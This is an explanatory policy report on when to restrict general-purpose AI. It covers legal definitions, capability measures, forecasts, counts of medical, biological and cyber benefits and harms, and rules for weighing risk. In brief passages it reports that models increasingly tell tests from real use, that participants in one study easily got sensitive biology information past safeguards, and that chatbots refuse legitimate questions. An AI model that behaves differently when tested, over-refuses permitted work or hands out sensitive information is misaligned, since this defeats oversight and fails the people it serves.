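# Deciding when to restrict general-purpose AI: weighing harms against benefits, and what prohibited uses can and cannot do

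## What general-purpose AI is and what it means to restrict it

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, unlike earlier AI products that did one thing, such as reading X-rays or filtering spam. Examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A program that drafts contracts can often also search a bank's software for security flaws. Because the same abilities produce both benefits and dangers, limiting one tends to limit the other. The balance between them also shifts as capabilities grow. Governments have to decide whether and when to restrict such AI. A restriction is any binding limit on a model or a product, from a rule about who may use it to a halt in development.

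### Models, systems and the people responsible for them

Much of the legal vocabulary comes from the European Union's AI Act of 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces general-purpose AI as a regulatory concept to that law, which defines models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model is a trained model that performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many products. A general-purpose AI system is a product that runs on such a model and itself serves many purposes. The model is essentially a very large file of numbers set during training. The system adds an interface, standing instructions, connections to other software, and safeguards, which are the technical and organisational measures that stop a system from producing forbidden outputs or taking forbidden actions.

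The American developer Anthropic released one underlying model as two products, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access. A rule about the model would apply to both products, while a rule about Fable alone would leave the model unchanged.

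One model can serve thousands of uses because of how developers train it. In self-supervised training, the model predicts a hidden part of its training data, usually the next fragment of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions. Nobody labels the data for a particular job. To predict text well in court judgments, program code and chemistry papers, the model needs some grasp of all three. A later round of training teaches it to follow instructions, so users can choose a task by describing it.

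OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises a single model for legal work, finance, accounting, laboratory science, programming and design, along with a configuration of it for lawyers. Users then find purposes that no developer listed. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a small USB keyboard into a games console. The model worked out the controls from the code of two existing apps and wrote six games. When told to start a business, it screened 22 ideas, chose a briefing service for equipment salespeople, and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues.

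The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market; a deployer uses a system in a professional capacity. OpenAI is the provider of GPT-6.2 Astra. A software company that builds a contract-review tool on it is the provider of the tool, and a law firm that uses the tool is a deployer. Someone who chats with an AI at home is neither. Product law also relies on a system's intended purpose, the use for which the provider designs and describes it. The contract-review tool's purpose is obvious, but a general chatbot's is close to "whatever the user asks", which causes much of the difficulty in regulating it.

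Schwab and colleagues point to a second difficulty. Training establishes a model's capabilities and every system built on the model inherits them, but inspecting any single application will not reveal them all. The problem is most serious at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time. A general-purpose model can be far from the frontier, since generality refers to the range of tasks it can do. The AI Act has an extra tier of duties for the most advanced models to address systemic risk, the large-scale risk that comes from high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

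### Four places to draw a limit

A government can draw a limit at a use, a capability, a behaviour or a stage of development.

| Limit at | Plain example | When enforcement usually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Police may not run AI video surveillance in public places without authorisation | Afterwards, through penalties for the user |
| Capability | No general release of a model that can break into well-defended networks by itself | Before release, through tests of the model |
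| Behaviour | An AI system must not copy itself to other computers, whoever asks | Before release through design rules, and afterwards through monitoring and penalties |
| Development | No training run above a set size without a licence | Before training, through control of computing power |

A use prohibition bans applying AI to a named purpose or domain. The best-known example is the AI Act's list of "prohibited practices". A capability threshold is a level of measured or presumed ability that triggers new duties or a halt, regardless of how the system is used. OpenAI applies one to its own models. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to cross the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI responded by limiting the model's most dangerous capabilities to a small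 group of vetted users.

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an essay by Stuart Russell and other members of one of the Forum's expert councils, distinguishes limits on uses from limits on behaviours by who commits the breach. A use limit constrains people, while a behaviour limit constrains the AI system, even when the user's request is legitimate. For example, an agent must not spy through someone's webcam to help with such a request. The distinction matters more as agents act with less supervision, because penalising users does little to prevent acts they neither ordered nor foresaw.

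Any of the four limits can be a red line, meaning that it must not be crossed whatever the benefit. The Forum's essay says a good red line forbids behaviour that is clear enough to measure and that nearly everyone finds unacceptable, and that it applies everywhere. The essay acknowledges that one of its own candidates, a ban on advice about weapons of mass destruction, does badly on clarity, because what counts as effective advice depends on the asker's intent and background knowledge. This is awkward because the harm is among the gravest on the list.

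Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, and found that prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. They also classify some bans by outcome, where the law forbids a harmful result however it came about. They attribute the focus on use to the fact that legislatures mostly regulate the conduct of legal persons, and in their view this means enforcement begins only after harm has occurred. The sample excludes all military rules, as well as the United States and China, where most frontier models come from, so it describes how other jurisdictions regulate models mostly built elsewhere.

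### From mild restrictions to strict ones

The mildest restrictions control access through identity checks or vetting for sensitive features, as with Mythos. Required safeguards are stricter. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, an older model answered users' questions about hacking or bioweapons, according to Faster, Please!'s *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* Anthropic adopted these measures voluntarily, but a legislature could make them compulsory, and they would then be restrictions in the full sense. Even mild measures have drawbacks. Another Fable 5 safeguard could degrade the model's performance on some machine-learning work. Anthropic apologised for it and withdrew it within two days.

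Bans on a use or a capability are stricter, and may be conditional, temporary (a moratorium) or absolute. Withdrawing a product already on the market is stricter still, and the strictest measure is to halt the development of more capable models.

Real cases fit this order less neatly. Louie reports in *TAI #209* that on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US Commerce Department issued an unpublished export-control directive. By Anthropic's account, the directive barred every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5. It was written as an access rule, but Anthropic concluded that the only workable way to comply was to switch both models off for everyone, so the effect was a withdrawal. How strict a restriction is in practice depends partly on whether the provider can apply it selectively.

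### Measuring progress

A plateau is a lasting stop or sharp slowdown in the growth of frontier capabilities. No single test covers everything a general-purpose model does, so researchers use composite measures to judge whether growth has plateaued. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes it as a basket of more than 40 benchmarks, or standard tests. The index combines the results into one score per model, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

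Epoch AI fits straight lines through the models that held the top score when they were released. The line for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, starts in September 2024 and rises by 14 points a year. The line for their predecessors, from March 2023 to February 2025, rises by 6 points a year. Based on data from 1 September 2026, the reasoning-model line projected a score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 then reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, which is at the upper edge of the interval and about five months ahead of the line.

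New top scores arrive at uneven intervals, so a long gap between them is weak evidence of a plateau. GPT-4 took the top score in March 2023, and in Epoch's data no model passed it until Claude 3 Opus did, by a third of a point, at the end of February 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) of 8 July describes GPT-4's stay at the top as a record. An observer who declared a plateau in early 2024 would have seen the faster trend begin that September.

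An index of this kind measures general ability, but a regulator needs to know about particular abilities. A ten-point gain could come from better tax advice or from better attacks on computer networks. A high score also does not mean that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch's own work tasks, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index. Epoch's July newsletter reports a similar gap in a complex board game, where AI struggled to learn from experience.

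Scores also depend on the conditions of the test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when the set-up let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard procedure, which removes that reasoning after every move. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that rival developers have no access to the set-up behind the higher score. Time and money also affect scores, so a model tested on a small budget can fall below a safety threshold that it would cross with more time to work. Researcher Noam Brown, quoted in *AI #172*, recommends that developers publish the computing budget behind each score and that safety thresholds take the budget into account.

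Finally, the index tracks only the models that outsiders can test, and developers have others. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's safety documentation, thezvi distinguishes the released model from a newer one inside the company. The evaluation group METR's estimate that AI speeds up AI research within Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, perhaps as much as 3, concerns the newer model. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model the company has released at that level. If AI is already accelerating its own development, extrapolating past records in a straight line may underestimate future progress.

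### How far forecasters disagree

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario "AI 2027", expects very fast change. In its November 2026 update, all the forecasters thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Clark, at Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human involvement. The researcher Ege Erdil expects much slower change. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in late November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

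These forecasts concern different milestones, so the gap between 2027 and 2040 does not cleanly measure disagreement, but it is wide enough that no policy can safely assume either date. Individual forecasts also change. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading developer would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's August forecast, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), was slightly earlier still. A law set to take effect on a forecast date would have needed amending before it came into force. Yet even Erdil's median puts full automation only fourteen years away, and many statutes remain in force much longer than that.

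### Why a verdict expires

Suppose a regulator had examined Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and found that its benefits outweighed its harms. Fable 5 scored about 162 on Epoch's index, with a margin of error of about three points. Five months later the top score was 174. The June verdict might still be right about Fable 5, but it would be weak evidence about the model people were using by then. New equipment can also make a verdict outdated, even when the model stays the same, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores show. An outdated verdict can be too strict as well as too lenient, because benefits grow with capability and safeguards may improve. A restriction that was justified in June may be needless or harmful a year later.

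The policymaker therefore needs a rule for when to decide again. The simplest rule sets a date based on the pace of progress. If a verdict holds until the frontier has risen *d* points, and the frontier rises *r* points a year, the verdict lasts *d*/*r* years. With an allowance of 7 points, it would last fourteen months at the pace before reasoning models, six months at the trend since September 2024, and about three months at the pace between June and November 2026. Because the index can miss a jump in one dangerous skill, the policymaker also needs to review the verdict after certain events, such as a serious incident or a test result above a stated level.

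Each round of the decision follows the same steps. The policymaker first counts the benefits and the marginal harm, which is the harm that occurs with a system minus the harm that would have occurred without it. The policymaker then chooses a rule for weighing the two. The rule has to cover catastrophes, whose likelihood analysts express as a hazard, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The third step is to choose what to restrict. Use prohibitions are the natural place to start, since most existing law takes that form, but the question is whether a ban on uses can contain a system that has no fixed use. The alternatives are capability thresholds, which also serve as triggers for restriction, and limits on development. The last step is to make the restriction effective, which requires agreement between states because the technology crosses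 borders as easily as software does.

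## Counting the benefits and harms of general-purpose AI

Deciding whether an AI system does more good than harm is partly a matter of adding up its benefits and harms, but most of them have no common unit. For example, neither an early cancer diagnosis nor a small chance of an epidemic has a market price. The evidence is also uneven. Some benefits are supported by a randomised trial with a hundred thousand participants, while some of the largest possible harms have never happened.

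### The world without the system

The count should include only marginal harm, meaning harm that would not have happened without AI. Suppose that fraudsters steal $100 million a year by email. A chatbot comes out, the total rises to $120 million, and fraudsters use the chatbot to steal half of it. A newspaper could accurately report $60 million in AI-assisted fraud. If nothing else has changed, the marginal harm is $20 million, because the fraudsters would have stolen the other $40 million with emails they wrote themselves. Benefits should be counted the same way, since a student who learns from a chatbot would have learned something from a textbook.

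Researchers use the word "uplift" for the change in what people can do once they have access to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the term covers both helpful and dangerous gains, and that the value of a gain depends on who benefits and for what purpose.

"Without the system" can mean a world without AI or a world that lacks only this model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, uses the second meaning. Reflection tested whether its new model, Beam, gave novices more help than an existing model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. It concluded that neither model gave material help. But the trial was small and its result was not statistically significant, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Comparing two models also can't show by itself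 how much more either one helps than a search engine.

The second meaning suits a decision about one product, because blocking Beam achieves little if Kimi K3 is just as useful to an attacker. But it misleads when everybody relies on it, because small increases add up. If each new model gives attackers 10% more help than the last, every developer can honestly report a small marginal harm, yet after ten releases attackers have about 2.6 times as much help as at the start. A regulator therefore needs both comparisons.

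A net total also doesn't show how benefits and harms are distributed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, estimates that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A pandemic caused with AI's help would reach all of these places, so people who get little from the technology can still bear a full share of its worst risk. Most of them live outside the countries where developers build the leading models.

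### Benefits in medicine

Medicine has the best evidence because it has a tradition of randomised trials. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, AI software assigned each scan to one radiologist or two and helped them spot suspicious areas. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same.

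The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a scan has missed them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without. For 100,000 women, that would mean 21 fewer missed cancers, but the confidence interval runs from about 62 fewer to 32 more. The trial was designed to test whether the software was materially worse on this measure, and found that it was not. The gain in staff time is clearer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. No trial has yet reported whether fewer women die with the software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* adds that the randomised evidence for higher detection comes from one trial, in one country, with one AI system.

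*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* identifies that system as Transpara, a neural network for reading mammograms, which is not general-purpose AI. Its benefits therefore should not be counted as benefits of general-purpose models, although advocates of "AI" in general often count them that way. Halting chatbot development would not affect Swedish screening, but a carelessly drafted law against "medical AI" could end the use of Transpara there. The trial also provides a baseline, because where a narrow tool already does a job well, the marginal benefit of a general-purpose model is only what it adds to that tool.

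Microsoft's MAI-DxO is built on general-purpose models. It coordinates several AI agents that play doctors with different jobs, such as questioning the patient, ordering tests and challenging the conclusions. In a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, the system and human generalists worked through the same simulated cases, starting from the patient's first complaint. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83.2% of 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for the doctors. On 325 emergency cases, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%.

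The 47-point gap on the hard cases overstates the benefit to patients, because the doctors worked alone. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* points out that in real life such cases go to specialists or whole teams, whom the study did not test. It also reports that GPT-5 solved 78.9% of the hard cases with a short prompt and none of Microsoft's coordination, so most of the ability came from a model that OpenAI had released in August 2025. Withdrawing existing models would therefore remove the benefit, but a halt to more capable ones would leave most of it in place.

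Science Media Centre Spain's *An advanced AI model outperforms medical diagnosis in a study* quotes the researcher Wei Xing on an experiment that tested doctors with and without AI on how to manage patients' treatment. Doctors scored 34% without AI and 41% with GPT-4, a benefit of seven points, while GPT-4 alone scored 42%. Xing suspects, however, that the doctors were deferring to GPT-4 rather than thinking for themselves. If that habit weakens their own judgement, it is a harm to weigh against the seven-point benefit, but nobody will be able to measure it for years.

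### Learning, work and everyday use

There are many trials of AI in education, but their results are harder to combine. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, report a gain from tools that teachers had designed. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews trials ranging from one in which 572 Nottingham students spent a single session on Esperanto to one in which 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone used Google's Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Two laboratory experiments with German programming students, one with 107 participants and one with 69, found effects of 0.25 and 0.42 standard deviations, neither statistically significant on its own. A gain of 0.42 would lift an average student above about 66% of their classmates, so small trials can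 miss effects that would matter a great deal to a school.

Speed is the easiest benefit to measure at work, but saved time has value only when someone uses it. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic comes from an unusually favourable workplace, full of expert users, so it is weak evidence about ordinary offices. In Swedish screening, radiologists can use the saved hours to screen more patients or shorten queues, or the clinic can employ fewer radiologists, and who benefits depends on that choice.

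Much of the benefit of a chatbot never appears in economic statistics. National accounts record what people pay, but many users pay nothing, and subscribers may value the service well above its price. Economists call this extra value consumer surplus, and can estimate it by offering people money to give up a service for a month. Bengio and colleagues estimate that leading systems have at least 700 million weekly users. If the average user valued a chatbot at $2 a month more than they paid, the surplus would be $16.8 billion a year; at $10 it would be $84 billion. Both averages are assumptions, and the total depends on which one is used. The average should also reflect what users would lose by going back to a search engine, rather than by having nothing.

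### Harms that have already occurred

The most quoted statistic on harm comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Schwab and colleagues cite 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. They treat such counts as a sign of a rising pattern rather than a complete picture. This caution is necessary because the number of recorded incidents is the product of how much people use AI, how often a use causes harm, and what share of the harm somebody reports. If use grew by more than 55%, the harm per use may have fallen. If use did not grow but journalists covered twice as large a share of cases, there would have been 22% less harm than in 2024.

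Counts can also be too low, because a victim of sexual blackmail may tell nobody and a victim of fraud may not know that AI wrote the message. A single entry can represent one lawyer's embarrassment or harm to thousands of victims. To turn counts into rates, a regulator would need surveys of victims and usage figures from providers.

Fraud and sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated intimate images of real people, show why the comparison matters. Bengio and colleagues find both well documented but say that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. Much of the fraud criminals now commit with AI replaces fraud they committed without it, so the marginal harm is the extra money they take. Before image generators, faking a convincing photograph of a classmate took hours and skills few teenagers had, so most of the harm from sexual deepfakes would probably not have happened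 without AI. Even without reliable prevalence figures, a policymaker could still conclude that a limit on sexual deepfakes would prevent a larger share of the harm it targets than a limit on fraud would. It would also block few legitimate uses, whereas preventing a model from writing persuasive emails would make it much less useful to everyone.

Bengio and colleagues report no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for later losses. Even a clear loss is hard to count. If a publisher stops paying a writer $40,000 a year and gets the same work from an AI system for $2,000, the publisher gains $38,000 and the writer loses $40,000. Society is $38,000 better off if the writer finds other work at the same pay, and $2,000 worse off if the writer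 finds none. The result depends more on the labour market than on the model, and the publisher keeps the saving in both cases while the writer bears the risk.

Some harms are too gradual to appear as incidents. According to Bengio and colleagues, early evidence suggests that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. AI companionship apps have tens of millions of users, and a small share of them, which may still be a great many people, show increased loneliness and less contact with others. Lonely people may also be more likely to seek out such apps, so researchers need a comparison group to tell whether the apps cause the loneliness.

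### How much models help novices in biology

Many developers and governments worry that a chatbot could guide someone with no training through making a biological weapon. This has not happened, but it is the harm that has been studied with the most careful experiments. The strongest test so far is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models with the safety filters off.

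Only four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), so the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The researchers therefore pooled the data from all tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

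AI helped novices much more in a study of biology work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices hard biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest of them. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study had only 57 participants, and ten of them alternated between working with and without AI instead of being assigned at random. Even so, the lower end of its range for the effect, 2.63, is about as high as the upper end in the laboratory trial.

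Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports a result of similar size. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn against directly comparing figures from such different studies. They conclude that AI so far helps mainly with digital tasks, because novices still lack the manual skill and experience that laboratory work requires.

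The figures can all be right, because making a weapon requires materials and skilled hands as well as a plan. Four times as many good plans would mean four times as many attacks only if planning were what stopped people, and the laboratory trial suggests that planning is mostly not what stops complete novices. People between novices and experts deserve more attention. Chan and colleagues argue that someone with basic university training may gain more than a novice, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers, and that an organised group can combine what AI tells it with its own skills and equipment. The trial tested beginners working alone, so it provides little information about trained people or organised groups.

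The same knowledge has benefits. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used AI models of proteins to speed up work on vaccines and treatments during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those models were specialised, like the mammography software, so most of that benefit should not be counted as a benefit of general-purpose AI. Protecting against misuse of general-purpose chatbots need not put that benefit at risk.

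### Frequent small harms and rare enormous ones

A million frauds a year at $1,000 each cost $1 billion. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $1 trillion catastrophe has the same expected annual cost. But police and banks see fraud every day, can measure whether a remedy works, and can compensate victims. With the catastrophe, society would most likely see nothing for centuries, then suffer a loss that no insurer could cover. Its expected cost is also much easier to misjudge. If the true chance is one in a hundred, the expected cost is $10 billion a year, and ordinary experience would not reveal the mistake.

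The absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence that the risk is low. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so general-purpose AI has been widely used for about four years without a catastrophe. If the hazard had been constant at *h* per year, the chance of four such years would be e^(−4*h*), which falls to 5% when *h* is about 0.75. By the usual statistical standard, this record therefore rules out only a hazard above 0.75, which would mean a catastrophe in more than half of all years. Four years is too short to distinguish a yearly hazard of one in ten from one in a million. The hazard has probably not been constant either, since the models of 2022 could do much less than today's.

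To estimate the probability of a rare disaster such as a nuclear meltdown, engineers identify the failures that could combine to cause it and use experience to estimate how likely each one is. If a pump fails one in every hundred times it is needed, and an independent backup does the same, both will fail together about once in ten thousand times. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why this method works poorly for AI. The method relies on engineers being able to list the ways a plant can fail, but a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that conceal the error. Analysts have written detailed scenarios of AI catastrophe, but they have few methods for estimating how likely those scenarios are.

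One proposal is to represent a scenario as a network of events, each with a probability that depends on the events before it, and to revise the probabilities as test results and incidents come in. This at least makes the assumptions visible. But experts still have to supply the first probabilities, and they find it difficult to give well-calibrated estimates. Their estimate for a rare catastrophe should therefore be a range, often a very wide one, and the policymaker has to choose a rule for acting on it.

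### One account with numbers: finding software flaws

Software flaws let attackers break into computers, and anyone who finds a flaw can repair or exploit it. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They also report that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their operations, and they leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

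A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose widely used software contains 1,000 serious flaws. Attackers find a share *a* of them and defenders find a share *d*. Of the flaws they find, defenders repair a share *s* on every affected computer before an attack. If the two sides search independently, attackers exploit 1,000 × *a* × (1 − *d* × *s*) flaws. We assume each exploited flaw costs $10 million. All the numbers in the table are invented except the 77%, which comes from a competition rather than everyday work.

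| Situation | Attackers find | Defenders find | Repairs in time | Flaws exploited | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | 20% | 50% | 45 | $450 million |
| Only weaker rival models | 8% | 40% | 50% | 64 | $640 million |
| New model, open to all | 10% | 77% | 50% | 61.5 | $615 million |
| New model, vetted defenders only | 8% | 77% | 50% | 49.2 | $492 million |
| New model, open to all, with faster repairs | 10% | 77% | 90% | 30.7 | $307 million |

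For the same model and users, the calculated effect of general release depends on the baseline. Release does $165 million of harm compared with a world without AI, but prevents $25 million of harm compared with a world in which attackers already have weaker rival models.

The result depends on the share of repairs that defenders make in time. Compared with the weaker rivals, general release reduces damage if that share is more than 44%. Compared with the world without AI, it has to exceed about 75%. Finding flaws faster is not enough to reach these levels. A hospital that cannot interrupt its equipment for an update stays vulnerable after the manufacturer publishes the repair, and attackers can study the repair to learn where the flaw was. The software company gets cheaper testing, while much of the remaining damage falls on organisations that are slow to update.

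When repairs are slow, vetted access does best, which supports OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-6 Astra's most dangerous cyber capabilities to selected users. Vetted access keeps this advantage only if the AI model does not leak and the vetted defenders still find at least 46% of the flaws. Below that threshold, general release becomes the better choice. Two people who use the same AI system will tend to find the same flaws, so defenders would already have found more of the flaws that attackers discover than the table's formula assumes.

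### Acting before the evidence is in

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities grow quickly but evidence about their effects arrives slowly, so acting early may establish rules that do not work, while waiting may leave society unprotected.

Critics of early action complain that speculative harms get too much weight, and the history of biological risk gives them some support. Chan and colleagues recount a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which chatbots suggested potential pandemic viruses within an hour. In a later controlled study, OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit, which was not statistically significant. In another, the research organisation RAND found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. Several developers nevertheless added safeguards in 2025 because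 they could not rule out that their models would help novices build weapons. A developer can never rule that out completely, so under this standard safeguards are added but never removed. The harm safeguards do is also hard to see, because nobody files an incident report when a chatbot refuses a legitimate question and a researcher loses a week.

The opposite objection, that requiring proof of harm means waiting until people are hurt, also has evidence behind it. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. GPT-5 came out the month the trial ended, and the best model now scores 24 points higher on Epoch AI's index. The trial's reassuring result therefore describes models well behind those now in use, and even for the older models it was consistent with more than a doubling of success. Chan and colleagues also cite a later analysis arguing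 that researchers have overstated the need for hands-on experience and that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus. According to Bengio and colleagues, tests before release have also become less reliable because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use.

Neither complaint settles the matter for every harm. Waiting is reasonable where damage appears early, in small amounts, and a government can still reverse course. Job losses among young writers fit that description fairly well, although the damage to the writers themselves may be neither small nor reversible. Waiting is a poor policy where the first clear evidence could be the catastrophe itself, or where the decision is permanent. A provider can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the underlying file for anyone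 to download. Restricting too early also carries a risk. A mistaken ban can last because, if nobody may use a system, nobody learns what good it would have done.

A government can also shorten the wait by funding research to obtain the figures that would change its decision. For software flaws, that means measuring how quickly hospitals and companies install fixes, which requires no dangerous experiment or access to a frontier model. For biology, it means repeating the laboratory trial with current models and participants who have some scientific training. The 2025 trial lasted eight weeks and involved 153 people.

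## Choosing a rule for when expected harm outweighs benefit

A policymaker who has estimated the benefits and the marginal harm of an AI model still needs a rule for weighing them. Under an expected-value rule, the policymaker picks the option with the best average outcome, weighted by probability. Under a precautionary rule, nobody may build the model until its developer shows that it is safe. A fixed limit forbids any model whose risk is above a stated figure, whatever the benefit. A fourth rule, for irreversible losses, is to wait as long as waiting is likely to bring useful information.

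These rules can give different answers even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose the future is worth 100 points without a certain model and 125 points with it, but the model has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, which is worth zero. Building the model has an expected value of 112.5 points, so the expected-value rule favours it. A precautionary rule forbids it, and so does a fixed 1% limit on extinction risk. If a year of testing would show whether the model is dangerous, testing first is probably the best choice.

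### The break-even risk

Let *V* be the value of the future without the model and *W* its value with the model if all goes well. If a catastrophe with probability *p* would reduce the value to zero, the future with the model is worth (1 − *p*) × *W* on average. This is more than *V* only if *p* is below 1 − *V*/*W*, the break-even risk. In the example, it is 1 − 100/125, or 20%. The break-even risk is about 1% for a model that would raise the future's value by 1%, and 50% for a model that would double it.

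If a catastrophe is worth *L* rather than zero, the break-even risk becomes (*W* − *V*)/(*W* − *L*). In the example, the break-even risk rises from 20% to 29% if the disaster leaves survivors and a future worth 40 points, and falls to 11% if the disaster is worse than extinction, such as permanent mass suffering worth −100 points. *V* should already be an average over good and bad outcomes, because the future without the model also has dangers, including wars and pandemics.

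An expected-value rule works best for frequent, measurable harms such as fraud, where a mistake will show up in the next month's figures. It also forces people to state their assumptions.

This rule works badly when *p* is a guess. If credible estimates in the example ranged from 0.1% to 40%, they would fall on both sides of the 20% break-even point, and the decision would depend on how much weight each expert received. The rule is also easy to abuse with large promises, because anyone who persuades a government that AI will make the future a thousand times better can use it to justify a 99.9% risk of extinction.

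### From whether to when

The break-even test gives a yes or no for a single model, but developers release one model after another, each more capable than the last. So the policymaker also needs to know when the next increase in capability stops being worthwhile.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) compares a year of progress with a year of risk. Continuing is worthwhile as long as the yearly hazard, multiplied by the value of a year of life, is less than the economic growth that AI brings. Jones measures that value in years of average consumption. In the United States, a year of life is typically estimated to be worth $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If AI brings growth of 10% a year, the highest acceptable hazard is 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year.

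Suppose the benefit stays at 10% a year, while the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every *n* months as models become more capable. After *t* months the hazard is 0.1% × 2^(*t*/*n*). It reaches the acceptable maximum, which is 16.7 times the starting hazard, when *t* = *n* × log₂(16.7), or about 4.06 × *n* months. Safeguards that divide the hazard by *s* delay this by *n* × log₂(*s*) months. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the hazard or how fast it grows.

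| Hazard doubles every | Stop after, with the starting safeguards | If safeguards halve the hazard | If safeguards cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 15 months | 22 months |
| 6 months | 24 months | 30 months | 44 months |
| 12 months | 49 months | 61 months | 89 months |

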